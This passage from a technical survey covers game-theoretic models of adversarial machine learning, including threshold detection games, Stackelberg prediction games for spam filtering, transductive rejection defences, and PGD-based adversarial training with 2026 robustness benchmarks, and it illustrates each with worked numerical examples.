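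An attacker gets 2 from pattern 2 and 3 − 4 × 0.25 = 2 from pattern 3, but only 1 from pattern 1, so has no reason to change. The defender's payoff per attacker is −2 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.25 = −2.5. With this mix, the defender catches one attacker in eight and raises a false alarm for one normal user in twenty.

Any fixed rule does worse against an attacker who knows it. If the defender never flags anything, attackers always use pattern 3 and the defender gets −3. If the defender always flags pattern 3, attackers switch to pattern 2. The defender then loses 2 to the attacker and another 2 to false alarms, for a payoff of −4. Flagging more patterns increases the loss from false alarms.

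The imitation is easier to see with many patterns. Dritsoula and colleagues computed an equilibrium for a game in which a user can access a server up to 100 times and each access adds 1 to an attacker's reward. The attacker's choices followed a scaled-up version of the normal traffic curve, but only over the more rewarding part of the range. With a detection penalty of 120, the defender chose most of the thresholds in that part with probability 1/120 each.

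### Knowledge, rationality and timing

Both models assume that each player knows the other's payoffs. In practice the defender has to estimate them, which proved difficult in the email experiments. Brückner and colleagues tried to infer ρ_A, the attacker's cost of making changes, from recent mail held out of training. The filter performed almost equally well on that mail whatever the value of ρ_A, so they had little evidence for their choice of 8, although the value mattered more on later mail.

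A wrong estimate can completely change what the attacker does while lowering the defender's payoff only slightly. In the worked example, suppose that detection lowers the attacker's payoff and raises the defender's by 3, but the defender believes the figure is 4. The defender then flags pattern 3 a quarter of the time. An attacker who uses it still gets 2.25, so every attacker does. The defender gets −2.75, compared with about −2.67 from the correct mix.

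Later models include the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's aims in the game. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) gives the defender a probability distribution over those aims and finds conditions for a unique equilibrium when the task is to predict a number. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) does the same for classification and shows that threshold rules with a few parameters still describe every equilibrium. The defender no longer needs to know the attacker's payoff, but still needs to know which payoffs are possible and how likely each one is.

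The models of Brückner and Dritsoula also differ in how much they depend on a rational attacker. Brückner and Scheffer pointed out that an attacker willing to lose money to hurt the defender could make a Nash filter do worse than a minimax filter. This cannot happen in the threshold game, because the defender's loss from false alarms depends only on the defender's rule and on normal users. Counting that loss as a gain for the attacker would make the game zero-sum without changing which pattern the attacker prefers, so the defender's equilibrium mix is also a minimax strategy. In the worked example, it guarantees the defender a payoff of at least −2.5 whatever the attacker does. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves a similar link to a zero-sum game for attackers who choose a route through a network or decide not to attack.

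This guarantee can make the defender too cautious against a predictable opponent. If attackers used an automated script that always produced pattern 3, flagging it every time would give the defender −1 instead of −2.5. But if the attackers noticed and switched to pattern 2, the defender's payoff would fall to −4.

The guarantee also depends on the model's payoffs, which do not suit every application. Dritsoula and colleagues assume that attackers keep their reward even when the defender detects them. This is reasonable for a malicious app that has already stolen data when the app store removes it, but not for a spam message that a filter blocks or a truck destroyed by a drone before delivering its cargo, since neither earns the attacker anything.

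Moves count as simultaneous if neither player knows the other's choice when moving, even if they move at different times. This is plausible for email providers and card companies, which do not publish their filters in full. Brückner and colleagues recommend a Stackelberg model if the attacker can study the filter first, and a repeated game if the defender can retrain on each attack. In the threshold game, the defender can announce the probabilities without loss, as in the two-sensor game, but has to keep each draw secret. If the draws leaked in the worked example, attackers would use pattern 3 whenever it was safe and pattern 2 otherwise, and the defender's average payoff would fall to −3.25, below the −3 it would get from never flagging anything.

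Dritsoula and colleagues also simulated a defender who secretly started using a second feature. At first the defender counted only how often a user accessed a valuable server. The new feature was the user's rate of failed connections, which tends to be high for someone searching a network for weak points. The defender's payoff rose while attackers were unaware of the change. Once attackers knew and both sides had adjusted, the defender lost most of this gain but still did better than with one feature.

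## Who commits first: Stackelberg prediction games and defences that adapt last

An email provider has to deploy a filter before spammers can react to it, and spammers can then send test messages until they know roughly what it blocks. The Nash prediction game leaves out this order of moves, because neither player sees the other's choice. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) keeps the same players and cost functions but makes the contest a Stackelberg game, in which the defender discloses the filter's weights w before the attacker alters the messages. Full disclosure is a cautious assumption, since real spammers rarely learn the exact weights, but it means the defender no longer has to guess which of several equilibria the attacker is playing.

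Let C_D(w, x′) and C_A(w, x′) be the two players' costs, and let R(w) be the set of altered samples x′ that minimize the attacker's cost for a given w. The defender has to find

min over w of [ max over x′ in R(w) of C_D(w, x′) ]

The inner maximum matters only when the attacker has several equally good responses, and then the defender prepares for the most harmful one. The problem is bilevel, meaning that the defender must solve the attacker's optimization problem to evaluate even a single w. Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when all objectives and constraints are linear, so no known algorithm solves every one of them in polynomial time. Much of the difficulty comes from limits on the attacker's moves. As w changes, the attacker's best response can reach one of these limits, which creates a kink in the defender's objective where gradient-based methods fail.

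### Moving along the weights

Brückner and Scheffer therefore removed the limits. They let the attacker move a message to any point in the feature space and, as in Nash logistic regression, used a smooth, convex loss ℓ_A and a squared-distance penalty. For message i, the attacker then minimizes

c_A,i ℓ_A(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (ρ_A/2n)‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²

Setting the slope to zero gives

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + τᵢw, where τᵢ = −(n/ρ_A) c_A,i ℓ_A′(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ)

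and ℓ_A′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the score. Every message moves in a straight line along w, because a change at right angles to w would cost the attacker something without affecting the score. The defender now has to work out only one number τᵢ per message, instead of a new value for each of several hundred thousand words. The attacker's problem shrinks to one equation per message, and standard software can handle the result. The problem is still not convex, so the software may stop at a solution that is only locally the best.

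The simplest case is an attacker whose loss is the score itself. If all messages count equally, τᵢ is −1/ρ_A for each, and every score falls by ‖w‖²/ρ_A. The defender can prepare by training the filter to score spam that much further above the threshold. Large weights increase the drop, so they help the attacker as well as the defender.

Brückner and Scheffer tested the model on later emails, as in the Nash experiments. The table counts the periods, out of 80, in which the Stackelberg filter with logistic loss did significantly better or worse than another filter:

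| Compared with | Stackelberg filter better | Stackelberg filter worse |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 69 | 6 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Stackelberg filter for a worst-case attacker | 48 | 9 |
| Invar-SVM | 30 | 18 |
| Nash logistic regression | 16 | 14 |

The near tie with the Nash filter suggests that the order of moves made little difference to these results. Both filters assumed an attacker with aims of its own, and that mattered more. The Stackelberg filter built for a worst-case attacker lost to the Nash filter in 57 periods and won in 2. As in the Nash experiments, the advantage over ordinary filters shrank as the training set grew.

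### When foresight is enough

The value of foresight depends on how much manipulation costs the attacker. Suppose, as an invented example, that an insurer predicts a customer's expenses from one self-reported figure x. The true value is 1, the honest figure is x = 1, and the prediction is wx. The customer would like a prediction of 0 and can report x′ instead, at a cost of γ(x′ − 1)². The customer therefore minimizes

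(wx′)² + γ(x′ − 1)²

The best response is x′ = γ/(w² + γ), so the prediction after manipulation is

γw/(w² + γ)

Raising w magnifies the figure the customer reports, but it also gives the customer more reason to report a low one. As w increases, the prediction rises to √γ/2 at w = √γ and then falls.

If γ = 4, the insurer chooses w = 2. The customer reports 0.5, and the prediction is exactly 1, so the insurer has no loss. An insurer without foresight would choose w = 1, which fits the honest figure, and would get a prediction of 0.8. But if γ = 1, no weight raises the prediction above 0.5. The best choice is w = 1, the same as without foresight, so knowing exactly what the customer will do doesn't help the insurer. Foresight removes the whole loss only if γ is at least 4. Below that, a squared error of (1 − √γ/2)² remains.

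Commitment still has some value when manipulation is easy. With γ = 1, if the insurer refits the weight to each new report, w rises from 1 to 2, 5 and 26, while the prediction falls from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.19 and 0.04. Keeping w = 1 is better, even though it fits the reported data badly. All this assumes that the insurer knows γ, which a customer might have reason to misrepresent.

### Faster algorithms

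The insurance example is the smallest case of the least-squares Stackelberg prediction game, in which both players have squared losses and the prediction is linear. With many features and a target z for the attacker, let α = ‖w‖²/γ. The prediction after manipulation is then

(w·x + αz)/(1 + α)

This is a weighted average of the original prediction and the attacker's target, and larger weights pull it toward the target.

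Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding showed in 2020 how to find the best w for this version in polynomial time, despite the general hardness result. Their method guesses a loss, checks whether any w achieves a lower one, and repeatedly halves the range of possible answers. Each check requires solving a semidefinite program, a slow kind of optimization over matrices, and a typical search takes about 30 checks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, proved that one semidefinite program is enough and then reduced it to a much smaller second-order cone program. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the halving method took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178 seconds and the cone program 0.37 seconds. They reported a speedup of more than 20,000 times, but the 0.37 seconds excludes 0.41 seconds spent preparing the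 data matrix. Including that time, the speedup is nearly 10,000 times.

The preparation becomes slow when there are many features. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoided it by changing variables:

w̃ = 2w/(√γ(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1)

The variables w̃ and α̃ always satisfy ‖w̃‖² + α̃² = 1, so each choice of weights corresponds to a point on a sphere of radius 1. The defender's task becomes an ordinary least-squares problem restricted to that sphere, and the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the data. In the insurance example, the prediction is (√γ/2)w̃, which cannot exceed √γ/2 because w̃ cannot exceed 1. The point α̃ = 1 on the sphere would require infinitely large weights, so the method assumes that some finite w is best.

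Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, developed another solver for the sphere problem. On artificial data with 15,000 examples, 30,000 features and almost all entries zero, it took 0.7 seconds on a laptop, compared with 1.3 seconds for an earlier solver and 342 for the cone program. With 90,000 examples, the earlier solver was faster, taking 2.8 seconds while the new one took 9.0. Computation is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for linear predictions with squared loss, and the harder question is whether real attackers behave as the model assumes.

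### Less convenient attackers

Neural networks and other nonlinear classifiers need more general methods. In *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019) simulate an attacker who improves an attack in many small steps. They calculate how the final attack would shift if the defender changed the classifier slightly, and use this to improve the classifier. One version of the method stores every step of the attack, which takes a lot of memory but keeps the running time almost constant as the number of variables grows. The other stores only the latest step, but its running time grows in proportion to the number of variables the attacker controls. Both versions assume that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs and that the attacker always has a single best response.

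Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, did not assume that the attacker has a single best response. Their attacker generates new messages instead of altering existing ones. They trained filters on the 2,000 oldest of 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and tested them on each later year. Up to 2001, the new filter was generally no better than ordinary logistic regression and often worse. In every year from 2003 on, it beat the 2011 Stackelberg model with at least one setting of how much spam the simulated attacker could add. That comparison favors the new filter, because a defender would have to choose the setting before knowing the results. Letting the attacker add a lot of spam usually made the filter worse, probably because the artificial messages no longer resembled real ones.

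An attacker with no limits can prefer gibberish. In an example from *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025), a spammer rewrites a warning about a compromised account. A version with the same meaning gives the spammer a loss of 0.869, while a string of random letters gives 0.443. An unrestricted spammer in the model would therefore send the random letters, although nobody would click on them. The 2025 model prevents this by requiring the altered message to stay similar to the original. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the numerical representations of the two texts, which is 0.992 for the rewritten warning and 0.735 for the random letters.

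In tests on later emails and product reviews, this limit made the filters' results much more consistent. Without it, the results depended heavily on the calculation's random starting point. The filters with the limit did only slightly better than the best results without it. The loosest limit tested, a cosine of at least 0.9, gave the worst typical results, which suggests that real spammers and fake reviewers changed their texts less than the model allowed.

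### Letting the defender move last

In the two-sensor game, a defender who moved last detected 80% of vehicles, compared with 40% for one who openly committed first. Moving last can also help the insurer. An insurer who sees the report x′ before choosing w, and knows that the true value is 1, can set w = 1/x′ and predict exactly 1. The customer can prevent this only by reporting 0, which adds a penalty of γ but reduces the customer's squared error from 1 to 0. The customer gains from this only if γ is below 1, so the insurer avoids all loss whenever γ is above 1, whereas an insurer who commits first needs γ to be at least 4.

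But if γ is below 1, moving last makes the insurer worse off. At γ = 0.81, the customer reports 0 and the insurer's squared error is 1. The insurer would have kept the error to about 0.30 by committing to w = 0.9.

In this calculation, the insurer knows the true value behind each altered input, which real defenders usually do not. A spam filter that adapts to incoming mail, for example, does not know which messages are spam. It can still learn from the messages as a group, an approach called transductive learning. Whether the defender moves last in practice depends on how often each side can update.

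Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Beyond Perturbations* that adapting last can work against a very powerful attacker if the defender may decline to classify some inputs. The defender first trains a classifier h on labeled examples. The attacker, who knows h and the whole procedure, then replaces any number of the test inputs with anything. Finally, the defender sees the unlabeled test inputs together and decides which to reject.

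Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more. If h were still wrong about many of the accepted inputs, the true rule would agree with h on the training examples and disagree with it on those inputs, so the search would not have ended. Rejectron rejects few honest inputs because they resemble the training examples, none of which it rejects.

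With n training examples and n test inputs, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε* = √[(2d/n) log₂(2n)] + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

The defender accepts and misclassifies at most a fraction ε* of the test inputs, and would reject at most a fraction ε* of the original, unaltered test inputs. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the allowed classifiers are. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, ε* is about 6%.

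The defender must see the inputs together because an attacker who finds one mistake in h can send the same input thousands of times, and the defender can detect the problem only from the cluster. But the guarantee does not limit how many altered inputs the defender rejects. If the attacker alters every input, the defender may have to reject them all, and someone else must then decide what to do with them. The proof also assumes that the true rule is one of the allowed classifiers.

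The defender can avoid rejections if the attacker's changes are limited. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) considers a defender who looks for a classifier that gives an altered input the same label as every original it could have come from, including the actual original, which the defender does not see. The classifier must also label the training examples correctly with the same robustness.

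### Attackers who foresee the adaptation

An attacker who knows how the defender will adapt can plan for it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, found that earlier tests of adaptive defences mostly did not include such planning. The attacks in those tests targeted the network before it adapted, or the version from the previous round. Chen and colleagues instead let the attacker run the defender's adaptation procedure in advance. The attacker alters a batch of images, simulates the adapted network, and alters the images again to fool all the networks simulated so far. The attacker knows everything except the random numbers the defender will draw.

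They tested several defenses on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, allowing each color value to change by at most 8 steps out of 255. Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) retrains the network on stored examples that resemble each incoming image. DENT adjusts some of the network's settings to make its answers on the incoming images more confident. The table gives the percentage of altered images that the network classified correctly:

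| Defense | Fixed network, no adaptation | Adaptive, attacker targets the fixed network | Adaptive, strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 0.0 | 94.2 | 8.0 |
| RMC, network trained on altered images | 44.3 | 77.9 | 39.6 |
| DENT, most robust of seven networks | 58.0 | 64.4 | 59.3 |
| Retraining with fresh random numbers | 45.3 | 72.1 | 54.1 |

Adapting with RMC made the better-trained network less accurate. DENT's reported gains were more than 20 percentage points, but under the strongest attacks the changes across the seven networks ranged from −0.6 to 2.4 points. DENT did even worse against an attacker who could collect many images and choose which ones to send together.

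Chen and colleagues also tested URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that does not use labels, with a neural network that reads traffic signs. URejectron worked against one common attack, but another produced images that URejectron accepted and the network misread. It also rejected harmless images that were only slightly brighter than usual. These failures are consistent with the theorem, because its bound is of little use for classifiers as flexible as large neural networks.

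Retraining with fresh random numbers was the only one of these defenses to keep a substantial gain, of almost 9 points. After receiving the altered images, the defender trains a new network from scratch on images altered to fool it. The attacker had altered the images to fool ten similar networks, but many of them did not fool the defender's new one. The gain may come more from secrecy than from moving last, because a network trained in advance and kept secret would also have differed from the attacker's ten. Training a new network for every batch also takes a lot of computation, and an attacker who trained more than ten networks might reduce the gain further.

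## Assuming the worst: minimax training

The more robust networks in Chen and colleagues' tests had learned from images altered to fool them. In this method, called adversarial training, the defender assumes that the attacker wants to cause as many errors as possible and is limited only by a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to an input. The defender therefore does not need to know what the attacker actually wants or what an attack costs.

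Statisticians had studied worst-case decisions since Abraham Wald's work of 1939. Lanckriet and colleagues applied the idea to classification in 2002. Their defender knows only the mean and covariance of each class, and minimizes the highest error rate that any distributions with those means and covariances could produce. Globerson and Roweis introduced an opponent in 2006, who may delete a fixed number of features from each input. The Invar-SVM filter in the email experiments prepared for an attack of this kind. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied the worst-case approach to deep neural networks. Their defender looks for

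min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change. L is the loss, and E is the average over the data. If L counts errors, this average is the adversarial risk. In most image experiments, ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single color value.

The formula describes a zero-sum Stackelberg game with the defender as leader. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that a randomized attack against a given classifier does no more harm than the best fixed one, although the defender may gain by randomizing among several classifiers.

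### Adversarial training step by step

The defender alternates between attacking the current network and improving it:

1. Take a batch of labeled training images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Calculate whether raising or lowering each color value would increase the loss, and move every value a small step α in that direction. If a value has left the budget, move it back to the limit. Repeat this several times.
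3. Keep the altered images fixed and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss on them.
4. Continue with the next batch.

Step 2 is an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), even though it increases the loss. Each repetition replaces x′ with Π(x′ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))), where Π moves values back into the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale and seven repetitions with α = 2.

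One large step would take less computation, but it does not work at this perturbation budget. A network that Mądry and colleagues trained against a one-step attack classified 95.1% of one-step examples correctly and none of the seven-step ones. The same architecture trained against PGD classified 45.8% correctly under a 20-step attack, compared with 3.5% after ordinary training. PGD training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label.

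PGD may stop at a local maximum and miss a more harmful change. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at widely separated points, but the final losses were nearly equal. This suggests that PGD usually comes close to the worst change that a gradient-based attacker can find, though it can't rule out rare changes that are much worse.

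### Why the gradient is usually right

In step 3 the defender treats the altered images as fixed, although the attacker would respond to new weights with new changes. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, justifies this shortcut. Let φ(θ) be the loss after the worst change. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and only one change δ* is worst, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A small change in the weights also slightly shifts δ*, the worst δ the attacker can choose. Because δ* maximizes the loss, this shift has almost no effect on the loss, and the defender can ignore it.

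The shortcut can fail if several attacks are equally bad. Mądry and colleagues stated that a step against the gradient at any one of them reduces the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. In a simpler, invented case, a network has two weights, and two attacks produce the same loss, with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). The defender considers only the first attack and changes the weights by −0.1 × (2, 1). The first attack's loss falls by 0.5, but the second's rises by 0.1, so the worst-case loss rises too. A smaller step in the same direction would also raise it.

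Lowering only the second weight by 0.1 would have reduced both losses by 0.1. This direction comes from mixing one-third of the first gradient with two-thirds of the second. Latorre and colleagues likewise look for the best mixture of the gradients from several attacks, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. Their method made networks robust faster early in training on CIFAR-10. But ordinary PGD training still gave better results for networks with some standard components, and Latorre and colleagues could not explain why.

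The theorem also requires the true worst change, which PGD may not find. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case where using the wrong change produces a gradient of zero, so training stops. The evidence that the method works for neural networks therefore comes mainly from experiments.

### A linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the defender can calculate the worst change exactly. Let y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier choose the sign of w·x. Its margin, y(w·x), is positive when the answer is correct. A change δ adds y(w·δ) to the margin, and the most the attacker can subtract is

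ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* = max of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

This quantity ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w, and the attacker moves the input along w, as in the Stackelberg model. If the budget limits each feature separately, the dual norm is |w₁| + … + |wₙ|, and the attacker shifts every feature with a nonzero weight by the full ε, so δ = −yε sign(w). The defender can train on the reduced margin y(w·x) − ε‖w‖\* without simulating an attack. This also avoids alternating best responses, which may never converge even for linear classifiers, as Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*.

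Suppose each object has two features. The first equals y for 90% of objects and −y for the rest. The second is always 0.4y. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.8.

| Weights w | Margin, 90% of objects | Margin, other 10% | Reduction by worst change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 100% | 0% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 90% | 90% |

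The second feature is the more accurate one, but the attacker can reverse its sign. The robust classifier therefore ignores it and loses 10 points of accuracy when there is no attack. A more complex classifier would face the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because the attacker can turn any object into one that also occurs in the other class by changing the second feature from 0.4 to −0.4 or back. Any fixed classifier that labels all unaltered objects correctly will therefore mislabel all of them under attack.

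### What the guarantee covers

If a classifier's adversarial risk is 26%, no attacker who stays within the budget can raise its expected error rate above 26%. This holds for attackers with any motive and any knowledge of the classifier, and for random noise of the same size.

That risk is difficult to measure because a test covers only the attacks tried. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly in such a test, is therefore an upper limit on the share that would withstand every allowed attack. Certified accuracy is a lower limit. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines it as the share of inputs for which a verification program proves that the classifier withstands every change within the budget. The two limits can be close. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists one small CIFAR-10 network with a robust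 accuracy of 32.6% and a certified accuracy of 32.2%, but that network classifies only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly.

The guarantee does not extend to changes outside the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded 0.3. White stripes on a green truck change many color values by far more than 8 steps out of 255, so a guarantee at that budget does not cover Russia's zebra paint. A budget large enough to cover the stripes would also include many changes that no painter would make. The guarantee also assumes that the unaltered inputs come from the same distribution as before, so it does not apply to a new type of vehicle.

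### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench ranks classifiers mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It excludes defenses that adapt or randomize when they receive an input. According to Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, all its competitive entries use adversarial training. In 2026 the best entries, together with the best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel (2026), *VanillaBench*, were:

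| Test and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same network, unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), 8/255 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 42.7% | 75.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet figure may be slightly too high. It comes from a network that uses a method called MeanSparse, and attacks designed for that method lowered the robust accuracy of a similar CIFAR-10 network from 75.3% to 73.1%.

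Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.0% on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, so the best result has risen by almost 30 points since 2017. Progress has slowed, and as of July 2026 the newest entry dated from 2024. Part of the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers comes from differences in network design. Bunzel found that robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or similar design on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

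The CIFAR-10 record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained on 300 million artificial images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual. They predicted from the results of many smaller networks that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power the defender used. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ operations.

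### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

In the email experiments, filters built for the worst case usually did worse than filters built for an attacker with its own goals. The attacker in adversarial training alters inputs even when this doesn't change the classifier's answer, which an attacker penalized for each change would not do. The defender loses accuracy on ordinary inputs by preparing for attacks that may never happen.

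Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an ordinary classifier gets every attacked image wrong, as the ordinary network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list does, and all errors matter equally. On CIFAR-10, the robust network is 5.8 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier on unaltered images and 73.7 points more accurate on attacked ones. It therefore makes fewer errors overall if the attacker alters more than about 7% of images. The threshold is about 16% on ImageNet and 33% on CIFAR-100. Weaker attacks would raise these thresholds.

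The defender may also have no better model of the attacker. Brückner and colleagues could not reliably estimate their attacker's costs even with real email, and a filter designed for one motive has no guarantee against an attacker with another. A defender who knows something about the attacker's limits can reduce the pessimism by narrowing the set of allowed changes, without fully modeling the attacker's aims. Benfield and colleagues did this in their 2025 model by requiring an altered email to keep roughly its original meaning.

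Image budgets need a similar correction. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that about 10% of all the altered images no longer fitted their original labels. One picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. Counting the network's answers to such images as errors makes the network seem less robust than it is. They recommend limiting attacks to images that still fit their labels.

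### Loss and error

Even if the attacker does want to cause errors, adversarial training may prepare for the wrong attack. As in the Nash prediction game, both players replace the count of errors with a smooth substitute, here usually the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Suitably scaled, the cross-entropy is never smaller than the error count, so a defender who reduces it lowers an upper bound on the number of errors. But an attacker who raises that bound does not necessarily cause more errors, as Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*.

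Their argument can be illustrated with ten classes and two possible changes to an image:

| | Probability of correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | correct |
| Second change | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | wrong |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy picks the first change and fails, although the second would have succeeded. Training on the first change does not ensure that the network resists the second.

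Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy. For each wrong class j, the attacker looks for the change that maximizes

f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)

where f_j is the network's score for class j and f_y its score for the correct class. The attacker then uses the change with the largest difference. If that difference is positive, the network gives a wrong answer. If even the largest possible difference is negative, no change within the budget can fool the network. The result is a bilevel problem, like the Stackelberg prediction game. The players' real aims are still opposed, and only the quantities they optimize during training differ.

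Robey and colleagues call the attack BETA. They used it to train a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10 and compared the result with PGD training. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly under two attacks, PGD and a refined version called APGD, at the best point in training and at the end:

| Training | Unaltered images, best point | PGD attack, best point | PGD attack, end | APGD attack, best point | APGD attack, end |
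|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 46.7 | 39.9 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 | 50.0 | 48.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

With PGD training, robust accuracy peaked and then fell as training continued, a problem called robust overfitting. BETA largely prevented this, but stopping PGD training at the right moment can also avoid most of the drop. At the best point, the two ten-step methods were almost equal under APGD, so the mismatch between loss and error seems to explain little of the remaining gap in robust accuracy.

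BETA was also useful for testing. On nine leading networks, its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's, although it used fewer steps and no restarts. But it needs a separate search for every wrong class, which means 9 searches per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

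## Whether an equilibrium exists, and whether the defender must randomize

In adversarial training, the defender commits to one fixed classifier. If the game has a pure equilibrium, no random mixture of classifiers can do better than the best fixed one. If it has only mixed equilibria, as in the two-sensor game, the defender may gain by randomizing.

Published results on whether a pure equilibrium exists seem to conflict. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, proved that their game has no pure equilibrium and that a mixture of two classifiers can beat any single one. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that a pure equilibrium exists. Both results concern two classes and an attacker with a perturbation budget, but they differ in the penalty on the attacker for making changes. Other results differ in which classifiers the defender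 may use.

### Three points on a line

In an example from Meunier and colleagues, half of all objects have the label −1 and lie at position 0 on a line. The other half have the label +1 and are split equally between positions −1 and 1. The attacker can move any object by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. "Left" outputs +1 for positions below −1/2, and "right" outputs +1 for positions above 1/2. Without an attack, each misclassifies a quarter of the objects.

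The attacker can make either classifier misclassify every object. Against "left", the attacker moves the objects at 0 to −1 and the objects at −1 to 0. The objects at 1 can stay there, because "left" already misclassifies them.

Suppose the defender tosses a coin for each object to decide which classifier to use. The attacker can still cause an error on every +1 object by moving it to 0, where both classifiers output −1. But moving an object from 0 to −1 causes an error only if "left" is used, and moving it to 1 causes an error only if "right" is used, so either attack works half the time. The adversarial risk is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

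The attacker has to randomize too. If the attacker always moved the objects at 0 to 1, the defender could switch to "left" and reduce the risk to 1/2. Sending half of them each way keeps the risk at 3/4 against either classifier, so this split and the defender's coin toss form a mixed equilibrium.

Meunier and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If both players may randomize, and the loss is bounded and meets a mild continuity condition, the duality gap is zero. This means that the lowest risk the defender can guarantee by committing first equals the highest risk the attacker can guarantee by committing first. A best attack always exists, but the defender may only be able to approach the best mixture of classifiers. In general, the theorem therefore guarantees only approximate equilibria, though these can be as close to exact as desired. An exact equilibrium exists if the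 number of classifiers is finite.

The theorem applies to any set of classifiers, but the value of the game depends on the set. Suppose the defender may also use a classifier that always outputs −1. It misclassifies half the objects whatever the attacker does. No other strategy can guarantee a lower error rate, because the attacker can move every +1 object to 0. All the objects are then in one place, half with each label, so any classifier is wrong half the time. The value of the game is now 1/2, and the defender achieves it without randomizing.

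| Defender's choice | Risk without attack | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Left" or "right" | 1/4 | 1 |
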